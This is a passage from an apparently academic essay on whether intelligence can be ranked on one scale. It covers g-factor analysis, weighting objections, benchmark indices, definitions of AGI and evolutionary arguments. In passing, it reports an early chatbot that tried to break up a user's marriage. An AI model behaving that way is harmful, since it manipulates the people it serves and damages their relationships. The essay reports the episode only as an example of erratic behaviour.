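Here g is the person's level of the general factor, and λ, the loading, is how strongly the test depends on it. The remaining part, s, is whatever affects this test alone, such as a special skill or luck on the day. If the scores are in standard units and the s parts are unrelated to one another, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. For example, if a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8 and a puzzle test 0.6, their correlation should be 0.48. Researchers start from the correlations and look for the loadings that best reproduce them.

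Principal component analysis, a related method, finds the weighted sum of the test scores that captures the most variation between people. If ten tests vary equally and all correlate at 0.5 with one another, the best sum captures 55 per cent of the total variation. If the tests were uncorrelated, no sum could capture more than 10 per cent. For human mental tests, the figure is usually about half.

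People's rankings on different tests agree well, and anyone who says that people can't be ranked by intelligence has to explain why. But the agreement doesn't prove that each person has a certain amount of one underlying ability. In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues showed that it could also arise through mutualism, in which separate mental abilities help one another develop. For example, a child with a large vocabulary finds reading easier, and reading then teaches her more words.

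A simplified version with two abilities shows how this works. Suppose each ability ends up at its starting potential plus half the final level of the other. Anna's potentials are 6 for language and 3 for spatial reasoning, while Ben's are 3 and 3. Ben reaches 6 in both, since 3 plus half of 6 is 6. Anna reaches 10 in language and 8 in spatial reasoning, since 6 plus half of 8 is 10 and 3 plus half of 10 is 8. She is better than Ben at spatial reasoning although they started with the same potential for it. In a large group of such children, the scores would correlate and a researcher could extract a g factor, even though the model contains no general ability.

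It is hard to tell from test scores alone which explanation is right, and both may be partly true. But if the human correlations come from abilities that help one another during childhood, there is less reason to expect them in a machine that acquired its abilities in some other way.

### From people to other systems

Chalmers warns that correlations between human abilities may not hold in machines. His warning applies even if g is a real property of human brains. People who run fast also tend to jump well because strong legs help with both, but a car can be fast without being able to jump.

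Another reason for caution is that the g factor describes differences between people, so abilities that nearly everyone has barely affect it. These include recognising a cup that is partly hidden behind a book and noticing that a friend is upset. A machine could get an excellent score on an intelligence test and still lack some of these abilities, so we can infer much less from an IQ score of 130 about a machine's untested abilities than about a person's.

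The same problem arises with other animals. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, an essay in *Wired*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) asks how one would rank an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a blue whale by intelligence. He points out that a squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human could do. In his view, intelligence consists of many types of thinking that come in different combinations and don't form a ladder, so it is meaningless to call something "smarter than humans".

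Kelly is right that the animals don't form an obvious line, but his conclusion doesn't follow. It can be unclear whether a long, flat box is bigger than a short, tall one, but a box that is longer, wider and taller than another is clearly bigger. Kelly predicts that AI will exceed us in many dimensions but that no single system will do everything better than we do. If that prediction makes sense, so does the opposite prediction that some system will.

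He argues for this prediction on the grounds that every design involves trade-offs, so a general-purpose mind can't do each thing as well as a specialised one. This is plausible when both have the same resources, but less so when the general-purpose mind has far more. A modern phone, for example, is both a better calculator and a better map than many devices that once did only one of these jobs. An AI system can also contain specialised parts and pass each task to the right one.

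### The problem of weights

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue more carefully against the linear model, their name for the idea that all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, along one line. Like Legg and Hutter, they define intelligence in terms of achieving goals in environments. There are very many possible goals and environments, and a system may do well with some and badly with others. A single score would require dividing them into types, measuring performance on each type, and deciding how much each type should count. They argue that every choice of weights would be arbitrary. One model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but another, about equally plausible, would give a very different figure.

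Their best example is vision. Working out the shapes and positions of objects in a cluttered room takes a lot of complex processing, as engineers discovered when they tried to make computers do it. A measure of general intelligence that excludes visual ability leaves out a large part of what human brains do, but if the measure includes it, it is unclear how to weigh it against solving verbal puzzles. Similarly, there is no set way to weigh learned knowledge against the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

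One possible reply is that the weights can depend on our purposes. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence humans devise would be too human-centred, and Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something we care about. An employer deciding whether to replace an accountant has good reasons to give bookkeeping a large weight and juggling none. Those weights are reasonable for that purpose, but they don't give a general measure of intelligence. An employer hiring for a circus would use different weights and get a different ranking.

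The symposium on Chalmers's paper, where Dennett's objection appeared, had 26 contributions but little discussion of whether intelligence forms a single scale. Awret's (2012) *Introduction* to the symposium reports the psychiatrist Chris Nunn's view that information depends on its context and that this makes intelligence harder to define. Other contributors attacked different parts of the argument. The philosopher Jesse Prinz, for instance, drew on the idea that we may already be living in a simulation. Chalmers wrote that he was mildly disappointed that no commentator had focused on the structure of the space of possible intelligences, since his argument's success may depend on it.

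### Savants and strange intelligence

If abilities don't have to rise together, a machine could become far better than people at some things while remaining worse at others. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) calls such machines savant systems, after savant syndrome, in which a person with a developmental disability has an extraordinary skill. She includes chatbots built on language models, which can write a ten-page paper in seconds but make up answers and tend to agree with what the user already believes. Schneider groups savant systems with superintelligent ones under the name "hyperintelligence".

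Schneider thinks machines may never match an ordinary person in every ability on the way to superintelligence. A machine with a superhuman memory would have to lose some of it to do so, and companies have little reason to make their products worse. A savant system could instead lose its weaknesses one by one until none remained. Many people expect machines to reach an ordinary human level before they overtake us, and anyone waiting for that stage might not notice how far such a system had advanced.

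Chilson and Schwitzgebel develop this idea by distinguishing familiar from strange intelligence. An intelligence is familiar to the extent that it resembles ours, in what it does or in how it does it. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's. They expect AI to be the strangest intelligence we have met, since it has no body like ours and no evolutionary history. They treat strangeness as separate from capability, so a strange machine may be very capable or not capable at all.

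Chilson and Schwitzgebel's evidence includes image classifiers, programs that label the objects in pictures. Researchers found that they could make a program give a picture a completely wrong label by changing the picture too slightly for people to notice. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to real patterns in the images that people can't see, although critics had taken the mistakes to show that the programs had learned nothing about the objects. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such mistakes to optical illusions, which nobody treats as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

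The comparison is fair, but it leaves out how predictable the errors are, which matters to anyone who has to rely on a machine. We know roughly when optical illusions occur, and we design roads and instruments with them in mind. A machine's strange errors are harder to foresee. A system that makes such errors could still be highly intelligent, but its average score would be a poor guide to whether it will succeed at a particular task.

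### Which comparisons survive

The objection about weights does not count equally against every comparison. Suppose that a person, a machine and a newer machine take three tests, each marked out of ten:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Average with equal weights | Average with weights 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Machine | 10 | 9 | 3 | 7.3 | 8.9 |
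| Newer machine | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9.0 | 9.0 |

With equal weights the person beats the first machine, but with the second set of weights the machine wins. If the first two tests have equal weight, the machine wins whenever the third test's weight is less than about 0.23. So two people may agree about every score but disagree about whether the machine or the person is more intelligent, only because they disagree about how much the third test matters.

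The newer machine beats the person whatever the weights are, because it does better on every test. It dominates the person, meaning it is at least as good at every task considered and better at some. It does not dominate the first machine, which does better on test 1. Dominance also doesn't depend on how each test is marked, as long as better performance gets a higher mark.

The size of the lead depends on the marking scale. The newer machine's average of 9 is 12.5 per cent higher than the person's 8. If the examiner squared every mark, the scores would be 81 and 64, and the lead would be about 27 per cent. No fact about the machine or the person shows which figure is right. If a machine dominates every person, the claim that it is more intelligent than all of them can therefore withstand the objection about weights, but the claim that it is several times as intelligent can't.

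The claim of dominance also depends on which tasks are on the list. If a fourth test is added, on which the person scores 8 and the newer machine 2, the machine no longer dominates. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates another across all the environments a computer could simulate, so this problem always arises if the list is long enough. A claim of dominance needs a stated list of tasks, and it is more impressive if whoever made the list had no stake in the result.

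Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires slightly less than dominance, because a machine has to surpass humans only in "virtually all domains". The exceptions matter only if they have enough weight. A machine that is one point ahead of humans on 99 tasks and five points behind on the hundredth still has the higher weighted average unless the hundredth task has more than a sixth of the total weight. Few people would give noughts and crosses that much weight, but some might well give it to moral judgement, and they would then have a good reason to deny that the machine was more intelligent overall.

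Chilson and Schwitzgebel propose abandoning the ranking from narrow AI through general AI to superintelligence, which goes further than their argument supports. They accept that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure, so they allow that some comparisons hold under all reasonable weightings of abilities. A superintelligent machine would likewise be more intelligent than people under all of those weightings. Whether such a machine is likely is a separate question, and they expect people to keep some advantages as long as human minds and machines are built differently.

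Chalmers has tried to avoid the problem. According to the blog Rationally Speaking (2009), when critics at a 2009 talk said that intelligence was too hard to measure, he answered that his argument needed only some quantity "G" connected with a set of cognitive capacities. The blog objected that he hadn't specified either G or the capacities.

### One factor in benchmark scores

Whether machines have something like g is partly an empirical question. Researchers can treat AI models as pupils and benchmarks as tests, then look at how the scores correlate. The *ADELE technical blog* reports that one 2023 study found three factors in language models (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while another that year found a single general one. It attributes the disagreement to changes in the models tested and to sets of benchmarks that covered too little. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues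 found that a few dimensions could describe most of the differences between publicly available language models.

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a more recent analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that the first principal component captures about half the variation in AI models' benchmark scores, much as g does for people. The benchmarks that contribute most to this component all have similar positive weights, from 0.19 to 0.30, although they cover subjects as different as graduate-level science, programming and games. Models that are good at one of these tend to be good at the rest.

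Part of this agreement probably comes from comparing old models with new ones. Among children aged five to fifteen, those with bigger feet read better, because feet grow and reading improves with age. Similarly, a model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 on almost any benchmark. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and warns that a wide range of release dates tends to raise such figures. A better test of whether one ability lies behind the scores would compare models released at about the same time.

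The second component in Epoch AI's analysis is much weaker, and only just distinguishable from chance. Models score high on it if they are good at doing tasks on a computer but relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI. This suggests that each company's choices about what to train for affected its models' abilities, in addition to any general improvement.

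Epoch describes two explanations for the large first component. The "deep" explanation is that models have a single underlying ability, so whatever improves it improves everything. The "contingent" explanation is that models have many separate abilities, and companies work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Similarly, a school whose pupils do well in both music and football may have unusually gifted pupils, or it may just have paid for good teachers in both. Benchmark scores look much the same under either explanation. Epoch counts the second component as weak evidence for the contingent explanation, and thinks the large sums companies spend on specialised training data may be stronger evidence.

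The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If the deep explanation is right, a model that greatly improves at mathematics and programming should also improve at tasks nobody trained it for, and a machine better than people at most things would probably soon be better at the rest. If the contingent one is right, companies will have to pay for each improvement separately, and tasks that nobody pays for may lag far behind. Epoch suggests testing this by checking whether scores on an unusual benchmark that the models haven't trained on still follow the general factor. This is difficult because outsiders rarely know what was in a model's training data.

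This evidence has another gap when it is used to support the claim that machines will exceed people, because the factor describes only differences between models. People have a different pattern of strengths. Most adults do very well on simple visual puzzles that many language models have found hard, but do little better than guessing on graduate-level chemistry or physics questions, which the best models now answer correctly most of the time. A single score can't rank people above the models on the puzzles and below them on the science questions. So even if one number describes AI models fairly well, people may not fit on the same scale.

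### What an index can measure

Epoch also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model one number. In September 2026 it covered 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI. The index relies on a method that psychologists developed to compare students who had taken different exams, as Epoch AI explains. In a simple form, the model's expected score on a benchmark is:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

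C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent, and its score approaches 100 per cent as C rises above D. The values of C, D and a are the ones that best fit all the known results.

The formula depends only on the difference between C and D, so adding 1,000 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions the same. Doubling every C and D and halving every a would also leave them the same. The index therefore has no true zero and no natural unit. Epoch AI calls the scale arbitrary and fixes it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. GPT-5's score is about 15 per cent higher on this scale, but it would be 67 per cent higher if the two scores were set at 30 and 50, which would fit the data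 just as well.

Differences on the index have some meaning. If the formula is right and the best score rises by ten points one year and twenty the next, progress was twice as fast in the second year. But the index can't show that capability is a single quantity, because Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which sets out the method, assumes one number for each model from the start. The evidence for a single quantity is how well the method's predictions match models' actual benchmark scores, and Epoch reports that the match is good.

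### The same model with different scores

A system's score on a task can depend on its harness, the software that passes information to the model, carries out its actions and manages what it remembers. So far we have treated each score as fixed. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that used memory features designed by OpenAI.

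Both figures are valid. The lower one is better for comparing models, because they all use the same harness, and the higher one is better for judging what the model can do with a suitable harness. People's performance depends on equipment too; long division, for example, is harder without paper. But anyone who claims that GPT-6 Astra is better or worse than people at these games has to state which harness it used.

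The case also shows why critics' lists of machine failures need checking. Trouble with unfamiliar puzzles is a standard example, but by late 2026 it was a large weakness of the best models under one harness and almost none under another. Schneider's example of erratic behaviour, an early Microsoft chatbot that tried to break up a user's marriage, dates from 2023, and she notes that companies have since made such episodes rarer. In February 2026, Chilson and Schwitzgebel still listed everyday visual scenes and manual dexterity among the things machines have trouble with. Other weaknesses remained in late 2026. For example, OpenAI's own agents often failed at complex coding tasks, though few people would find those tasks easy.

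The argument against a single scale would hold even if machines overcame all of these failures, because there would still be no correct set of weights. But the choice of weights would affect the ranking less as machines came closer to matching or beating people at every task. A critic could always add new tasks, such as tying a child's shoelaces, but would then have to explain why they test intelligence.

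### Ratios with a unit

Some figures like "ten times" have a clear meaning, but they are ratios of something other than intelligence, such as speed. Even these depend on what one counts. If a doctor diagnoses 90 out of 100 cases correctly and a machine 99, the machine gets 1.1 times as many right but makes a tenth as many mistakes. Both ratios are correct, so a company that wants its machine to sound many times better than a doctor can cite the second.

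The same applies to time horizons, which the research organisation METR uses to measure AI models. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Hours have a true zero, so a horizon of eight hours is twice a horizon of four. But a person who can finish an eight-hour task isn't usually twice as intelligent as one who can finish only a four-hour task, and doubling a model's horizon doesn't necessarily mean doubling its intelligence either.

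Claims about growth often have the same hidden problem. Notes from the Circus reports that Sam Altman has written that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If models can only be ranked by intelligence, the formula adds nothing to the claim that more resources make a more intelligent model, since the square root of the resources would give the same ranking. If the formula means that benchmark scores rise by a fixed amount each time the resources double, it can be tested, but it is a claim about those benchmarks.

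The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner used school years instead, comparing GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a "smart high schooler". But a model's abilities need not develop together as a child's do. A preschooler can recognise her mother in a crowd, for example, while GPT-2 could handle only text. Extending the comparison beyond high school to predict greater-than-human intelligence assumes that the school levels measure a single quantity and that the next steps will be the same size as the last.

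## Using human beings as the point of comparison

Anyone who claims that a machine is more intelligent than people should say which people. Suppose a program translates among forty languages. No living translator knows as many, but the best Finnish translator may translate a Finnish poem better than the program does, and an agency that employs the best translator for each language may outperform it in all forty. Someone who reports that the program "outperforms human translators" could mean the average translator, the best one, or the agency.

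A comparison with specific people can still go wrong if it rests on false assumptions about human ability. Some people treat the range of human intelligence as the whole range of possible intelligence, which puts Einstein close to the top. Others measure every mind against an imagined human who performs better than real people do.

### From the mouse to Einstein

Yudkowsky's essay *My Childhood Role Model* uses two drawings to argue against the idea that Einstein is near the top of the scale of intelligence. The first shows what he takes to be the everyday view, a line that runs from "village idiot" to Einstein. The second shows a much longer line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the low end. He thinks everyday life misleads us because we deal socially only with other people, and so notice their differences more than what they have in common.

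Yudkowsky measures distance on the line by how much brain designs differ. Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts, with perhaps some minor genetic differences, while he says a chimpanzee's brain is much further from both. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky had reserved that end for imaginary minds such as a computer the size of a planet. He admits that arguing from science fiction is a fallacy, though he thinks reading it helps people imagine minds unlike their own.

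Eliezer Yudkowsky places the village idiot close to Einstein on the scale of intelligence and a mouse far below both, but it is hard to state this view without already assuming that scale. He points out that all humans have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. A mouse also has a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so a list of shared parts puts the mouse fairly close to Einstein too. Neuron counts separate mice from humans more clearly, since a mouse has about 70 million neurons and a person about 86 billion, and people differ from one another by much less than that. But neuron counts would also rank the African elephant, which has about 257 billion, above humans. The usual reply is that nearly all of the elephant's neurons are in its cerebellum and that neurons elsewhere matter more for intelligence. That may be right, but people find it convincing partly because they already believe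 elephants are less intelligent than humans.

Another way to measure the human range is by how long engineers take to cross it, and the results are mixed. Chess programs could beat beginners by the 1960s, but none beat the world champion in a match until 1997. In Go, a program first beat a professional in an even game in October 2015, and five months later one beat Lee Sedol, among the strongest players in the world. Yudkowsky's drawing fits the progress in Go from professional to top player much better than it fits chess, and neither game shows how wide the human range is in physics.

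Yudkowsky also says that a chimpanzee couldn't tell Einstein from the village idiot. This is probably true, but it shows only that chimpanzees are poor judges of human intelligence. Someone who can't read Chinese can't tell a great poem from a shopping list in that language, even though the two are very different.

One version of the picture lists abilities instead of showing distances. An ordinary adult can do most of what Einstein did in a typical day, such as holding a conversation or reading a timetable, and a mouse can do none of it. Hofstadter could answer with a list of discoveries in physics, on which Einstein scores highly and most people score the same as a mouse. The everyday list is probably a better guide to how much a brain would have to change to become Einstein's, and the physics list to how much difference the change would make.

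Yudkowsky's strongest point is more modest and doesn't need a scale. The cleverest person so far may be nowhere near the limit, just as we can't learn much about how high a building can be from the tallest house in a village. But this doesn't show that anything much more intelligent is possible, and the long line to the right of Einstein illustrates that conclusion without giving evidence for it.

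### The idealised human

In his 2013 paper *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner called the opposite mistake anthropofabulation. People who make it define a vague mental term, such as "memory", so that only human-level performance counts, and they exaggerate how well humans normally perform. They therefore set a standard that most people fail to meet much of the time.

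Buckner's main example is a dispute about whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, the ability to work out what others see, want or believe. Chimpanzees that compete for food take some account of what their rivals can see, but largely fail in experiments where they have to cooperate. Some researchers think success in competition is enough to show a theory of mind. Sceptics, such as the psychologist Daniel Povinelli, require an ability to reason about mental states across very different situations. Yet Povinelli has conceded that people don't rely on this ability in most everyday dealings. A woman who reaches for her coat when she sees her husband glance at the clock may be responding to the glance, without any theory about his beliefs.

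Buckner's remedy comes from David Hume, who held that the same explanation should apply to any mental operation that people and animals share. This means being as sceptical about humans as about animals, and testing both under similar conditions. Buckner cites a review by the primatologist Christophe Boesch, who found that many experiments had compared captive chimpanzees with free humans, or had tested children with their parents nearby but apes without theirs. Buckner still accepts a test that animals fail, as long as real people typically pass it.

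Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, used the same idea to defend neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the connections between many simple units. Critics complain that these networks need far more data than people do. AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee, played over 100 million games against itself, while Lee cannot have played more than 50,000. People also seem able to learn a new handwritten character from a single example. Buckner replies that human learning uses more examples than we tend to assume. An adult who copies an unfamiliar letter at first sight has been looking at lines and curves for decades. Critics also complain that nobody can see why a network reaches its decisions. Buckner answers that human decisions are opaque too, and psychologists have often caught people inventing reasons for things they did on a whim.

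These replies make the comparison fairer, but they don't show that neural networks are intelligent, and Buckner doesn't claim that they do. They also don't remove every difference. Lee's years of looking at the world probably taught him little about Go, so even on a generous count he learned from far fewer examples than AlphaGo did.

A very high human standard is sometimes appropriate. Good's ultraintelligent machine, for example, has to beat the best person at each activity, so a critic is right to test it against champions. But it is a mistake to call that standard "human level".

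### Whether human-level AI has arrived

People who agree about what machines can do still disagree about whether those machines have reached the human level. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tried to settle the standard by defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Gary Marcus, one of their best-known critics.

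Hendrycks and colleagues make their definition of AGI measurable by using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from correlations between test scores. They take ten broad areas from the theory, adapt human tests for machines, and give each area a tenth of the total score. A system that scores 100 per cent counts as AGI.

| Area (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
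|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, a combination that would be very odd in a person. Later models may well score higher.

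Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that scores 90 per cent for speed and zero for storing memories still earns nine points towards AGI, and Reynolds doubts that a system unable to retain anything new is generally intelligent. But this definition requires 100 per cent, so such a system would never count as AGI. The weights matter more for judging how close a machine is to AGI. If mathematics were worth 30 points, reading and writing together another 30, and general knowledge 20, with the other seven areas sharing the remaining 20 equally, GPT-5 would score 86 instead of 57.

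Requiring full marks also excludes some generally intelligent people. A well-educated adult who has been deaf from birth would lose most of the points for hearing, and so fall short of a standard meant to describe well-educated adults. Henry Molaison, an American who could no longer form lasting memories of new events after a brain operation in 1953, would also fall short, though he still scored above average on an intelligence test. One could reply that the definition is only for machines, but then we need a reason why a machine must have an ability that a generally intelligent person can lack.

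Some of the sample questions are also harder than the definition suggests. One asks for the shape of the sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, and another for the role of the Guardian Council in Iran. Few educated people could answer both, so the questions look like a mild case of anthropofabulation, even though Hendrycks and colleagues say that they are not combining the knowledge of all educated people into one superhuman standard.

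In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it does. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their view that the conclusion is "straightforward" when comparisons are fair and not biased in favour of humans. According to Erika Johnson's description for the University of California, the comment sorts the evidence into three levels. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next requires gold medals at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few humans achieve. According to the comment, the best language models already meet the first two, and general intelligence doesn't require the third.

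Chen and colleagues say this is how we judge intelligence in people. That is roughly true, but a mathematics medal or a high IQ score is much weaker evidence about a machine's other abilities than about a person's.

The comment also criticises sceptics who predict failure just beyond what machines can currently do. *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026), a page of notes on the comment, quotes the charge that this is "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism". The criticism is fair against people who raise the standard after every success, but not against anyone who wrote down a demanding standard beforehand and has kept to it.

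*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post in reply, notes that the comment shifts from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The shift matters because general intelligence can come in degrees, while many people use "AGI" for a milestone they expect to change the economy. The post's larger objection is to the question itself.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a different problem for the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. It is an open question whether human tests measure the same property when they are adapted for machines. For example, psychologists test working memory by reading out a list of digits and asking the person to repeat it. A language model that receives the list as text can look back at it, so full marks would not show how much it can hold in mind, as they would for a person.

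### Facts and standards

One way to sort these disagreements is to imagine that both sides know everything a machine has done and would do if tested. If they still disagree, it is probably about the standard.

Some of these questions are factual, such as whether GPT-5 can keep new information from one conversation to the next, or whether a model solved an olympiad problem or had seen the solution during training. Whether general intelligence requires lasting memory depends on the standard we choose. The digit test raises both kinds of question, because studying how the model produces its answers would help, but somebody would still have to decide how similar its method must be to a person's. The same machine could therefore score 57 per cent on one definition and count as generally intelligent on the other without either side making a factual mistake.

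We can still have reasons to choose one standard over another. Buckner suggests judging a definition by how many cases it covers and how much we can learn from it about them. An employer who wants to leave a machine in charge of customer accounts for a year needs to know whether it remembers last month's complaints, so the stricter standard is more useful to her. The less strict one is enough for a historian asking whether machines have done what Turing hoped for in 1950.

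More technical knowledge may not settle disputes about whether AGI will transform society. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that people who disagree about this often differ over non-technical assumptions, including whether intelligence has to be biological. An engineer who knows far more than a philosopher about how a model works may still have no special authority on that question.

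### Minds that are not versions of ours

Comparing everything with humans also makes other minds look like better or worse versions of our own. In 1984 the philosopher and computer scientist Aaron Sloman proposed starting instead from the "space of possible minds". He predicted that this space would prove "not one-dimensional, like a spectrum", and would have many extremes (quoted in Ball, 2022). He also rejected the idea of a single boundary between things with minds and things without. He wanted researchers to describe each system, from thermostats and amoebae to people, by what it can and can't do, and then to explain what gives it those abilities.

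Sloman later set out the method in more detail in *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*. He argued that researchers should study the requirements that different minds meet, the possible designs for a mind, and how the two are related. For example, a weaver bird has to build a nest that holds together in the wind, and several designs of brain might be able to do this. If one design does at least as well as another on every requirement and better on at least one, it is more intelligent in a fairly clear sense, but often each design is better on some requirements.

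In *The Space of Possible Minds*, a talk on Sloman's idea, the AI researcher Shanahan (2018) includes in that space extraterrestrial minds, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every kind of AI that people could build. If the space is that large, human minds probably occupy a small part of it, but it doesn't follow that the rest contains anything more intelligent. Similarly, the parts of a bicycle could be arranged in far more ways than anyone has tried, but most of those arrangements wouldn't produce a better bicycle.

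The philosopher Dimitri Coelho Mollo has proposed that AI research can explore this space by building unfamiliar systems and studying how they work, which can reveal ingredients of intelligence that neither people nor animals have. He gives the example of combining invented concepts, where language models can be as accurate as people while probably working in a very different way. Such a system is scientifically interesting even if it does not outperform people. This exploration matters for the claim about greater intelligence because it can find actual examples, which are better evidence than the size of the space.

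### Recognising a foreign intelligence

An observer could easily overlook an intelligence whose goals and methods are unlike ours. Buckner warns against testing animals only on tasks from human psychology, without considering how they live. Figdor (2022), in *What Could Cognition Be, If Not Human Cognition?*, proposes identifying mental abilities as biologists identify body parts, by evolutionary descent. Biologists count a bat's wing and a human arm as versions of the same limb because both come from a common ancestor's forelimb, even though only the wing is used for flight. This approach avoids making humans the standard for other animals, but it helps little with machines, which have no evolutionary ancestors.

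In 1890, the psychologist William James proposed that pursuing a fixed goal by varying means is a sign of mind, a test that does not depend on ancestry. Iron filings separated from a magnet by a card stay pressed against the card, but Romeo, separated from Juliet by a wall, finds another way to reach her. An observer can apply the test without sharing the goal or approving of it.

Getting around an obstacle is weak evidence on its own, because water also flows around obstacles on its way to the sea. Stronger evidence would be a system moving away from its apparent goal for a while in order to reach it later, as a person does when walking back to the house for a ladder. The observer should also state the goal before introducing the obstacle, because one can always invent a goal afterwards that fits what happened. For example, one could say that a motionless stone has the goal of staying where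 it is.

Suppose a machine on a beach spends each night moving pebbles into patterns that mean nothing to us. We guess that its goal is to keep white pebbles from touching, and we put a heap of them in its path. If it spreads them out, and does so again when we block its usual route, we have some evidence that it pursues that goal flexibly. We still can't say whether it is more intelligent than we are, because the comparison would require a task that both of us attempt. A machine that pursued its goals only over centuries might not give us even this evidence, so failing to recognise intelligence is weak evidence that there is none.

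This difficulty is less of a problem for the usual claims about superintelligence, because they concern medicine, engineering and other things that people already do. If a machine does these things better than we do, we can check some of its ability, even if we can't follow how it does them.

### A word with a history of ranking people

In *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020), the philosopher Stephen Cave argues that the word "intelligence" carries values from its history, because people have long used claims about intelligence to justify ruling over others, including men over women and colonial powers over the peoples they conquered. In the early twentieth century, several American states sterilised people whom officials had classed as feeble-minded, often using intelligence tests. Cave thinks this history still affects debates about AI. For example, people who believe the more intelligent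 are entitled to rule may be quicker to fear that an intelligent machine would rule them.

Fisher and Severini report that the AI critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace optimism about advanced technology less to science than to an ideology friendly to authoritarianism and to a second wave of eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children.

This history doesn't rule out machines becoming more intelligent than people. Astronomy developed alongside astrology, and that doesn't make its account of how the planets move wrong. We can test a claim about a specific task, for instance that a machine will design better drugs than any chemist, without using the word "intelligence".

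The history can still affect the inference, because it may influence which tasks people include in a test. Professors who write an intelligence test are likely to include tasks that professors do well and leave out others, such as calming a frightened child. A machine that is good at professors' work can then seem more capable in general than it is.

Historical conquests may be poor evidence that greater intelligence brings power. Conquerors often inferred from their victories that they were more intelligent, so it is circular to cite those victories to show that the more intelligent side usually wins. To use a conquest as evidence, one would need a measure of each side's intelligence that doesn't depend on the outcome, and a way to separate the effect of intelligence from that of guns and disease.

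## Arguing from evolution that greater intelligence is possible

In Yudkowsky's drawing, the line continues far to the right of Einstein. People who think something could be that intelligent often appeal to evolution, using two different arguments. One is that natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. The other is that it would be surprising if natural selection had happened to stop at the highest possible level of intelligence. The arguments are easy to confuse, but only the second is about intelligence greater than ours. The first, even if it succeeds completely, shows only that machines could match people.

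### Evolution as proof that it can be done

Chalmers gives the first argument two premises:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution did this, then people can produce human-level artificial intelligence before long.

He concludes that such AI will exist unless something stops people from using their ability to build it, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a ban. "Before long" means within centuries. The words about mechanism and miracles clarify what an opponent has to deny. Someone who thinks that God guided evolution, or that it needed extraordinary luck, will reject the first premise, while someone who thinks that it needed an enormously complex history that nobody could repeat will reject the second.

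Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, quote the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared building intelligent machines to building flying ones. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it. Natural examples like these are good evidence that a technology is possible, but weaker evidence that it will come soon, since people had watched birds for thousands of years before the Wright brothers flew in 1903.

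One way to produce intelligence would be to rerun natural selection on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much computing this would take. They allow for 10^25 neurons in all the world's animals. Even a very simple simulation needs about 1,000 calculations a second for each neuron, and to fit a billion years of evolution into one year it would have to run a billion times faster than life:

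10^25 neurons × 10^3 calculations × 10^9 = 10^37 calculations a second

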